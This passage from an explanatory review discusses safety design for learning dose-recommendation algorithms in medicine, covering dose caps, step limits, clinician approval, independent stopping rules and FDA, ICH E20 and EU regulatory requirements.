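Designers should also expect the algorithm to try the maximum allowed dose often. *Failure modes and mitigations for Bayesian optimization of neuromodulation parameters* (Dastin-van Rijn and Widge, 2025) reports simulations in which standard methods failed to find the best setting reliably when its effect was small compared with the random variation, mainly because they tried the edges of the range too often. The maximum should therefore be a dose that is safe to give repeatedly.

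#### Limits on the change per step

A step limit protects against a response curve that is steeper than the model assumes. If the learner wrongly certifies 9 units as safe for a patient now on 5, a one-unit limit caps the next dose at 6. The outcome at 6 may reveal the error.

A step limit has to come with a waiting period. Four one-unit increases in four days still take a dose from 5 to 9 units, and with a slow drug all four may happen before the first has had its full effect. Step limits can also be too strict on decreases. After a severe low, the system should be able to lower the dose by as much as necessary.

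#### Clinician approval

Having a doctor approve the recommended dose is the best protection against missing context, because a doctor on a ward round can see that a patient is vomiting or about to have surgery even if the system has no field for it.

How well a doctor's approval protects patients depends on whether the doctor still checks each recommendation. In the trial by Ying and colleagues, doctors accepted 752 of 760 recommendations. Nearly all of the doses may have been good, but if 2% had been unsafe, or about 15 doses, the doctors would have approved at least seven unsafe doses even if all eight rejections were correct. Doctors also tend to trust a system more as they use it. When Wang and colleagues had doctors review the same 40 plans twice, at least two weeks apart, the doctors adopted a larger share the second time (77.5%). A hospital could test whether its doctors are paying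 attention by occasionally including a wrong recommendation that the software would block if anyone approved it.

Overrides also affect learning, so the system must record the dose the patient received, not the one it proposed. It should also record why the doctor changed the dose, because doctors override doses for patients whose condition the data don't capture.

#### Stopping rules

A stopping rule can detect that the model is wrong. The learner calculates its safe set as if its assumptions were true, so it may keep classifying doses as safe while patients come to harm. A separate monitor can count bad outcomes. If the design is meant to limit these to 1% of doses, the chance of three or more in the first 50 doses is at most about 1.4%. Three bad outcomes would be a good reason to stop and return everyone to usual care. Unlike SAFE-T's rule, which ends a trial when no dose qualifies, this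 rule doesn't depend on the learner's estimates.

The threshold has to allow for repeated checks, since daily checks will eventually produce a false alarm. For harms such as a brain haemorrhage, one event should be enough to pause the system.

The designers must choose these limits before the trial. Trella and colleagues call design decisions a "one-way door", because changing the algorithm partway through can undermine the validity of a preregistered trial. The original plan should therefore include any fallback, including a return to usual care.

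### What regulators ask

In the United States, a manufacturer usually needs a new FDA review before making a change that could significantly affect a device's safety or effectiveness. Under the FDA's guidance on predetermined change control plans for AI-enabled devices, which became final in December 2024, the manufacturer can instead describe the planned changes in its original application, explain how it will collect data, retrain, test and release each one, and assess the risks. If the FDA authorises the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without applying again.

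The guidance covers changes that software makes automatically, and changes that differ between hospitals or patients. A learning dose recommender could therefore qualify if its intended use stays the same and every update passes the tests in the plan. Such a plan suits a system that retrains every few months on checked data much better than one that revises its safe set after every meal. A plan doesn't authorise experiments on patients. A study of a significant-risk device needs separate approval from the FDA and an ethics board.

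For drug trials, the main new document is E20, a guideline on adaptive designs from the International Council for Harmonisation (ICH), which writes common standards for drug regulators. The draft released for consultation in June 2025 concentrates on trials meant to confirm that a drug works. Under the draft, sponsors should plan every adaptation in advance, justify it, control the risk of a false conclusion, produce reliable estimates of the effect and restrict access to interim results. A bandit can meet the first requirement because its rule for choosing doses is fixed, even though the doses aren't. Reliable estimates are harder to produce, for the reasons that led Kanrar and colleagues to keep a minimum probability of choosing each dose.

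In the European Union, software that recommends doses is normally a medical device under Regulation 2017/745. Software that informs treatment decisions is in class IIa or higher, and in class III if a wrong decision could cause death or irreversible harm. These classes all require assessment by an independent body, and significant design changes can require another assessment.

The EU's AI Act adds duties for AI in such devices, including human oversight and risk management. Under a provision much like the American one, changes to a system that continues to learn after it goes on sale don't count as a substantial modification if the provider specified them at the first assessment. The Act came into force in August 2024, and these duties were originally due to apply to medical devices from August 2027, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed a delay.
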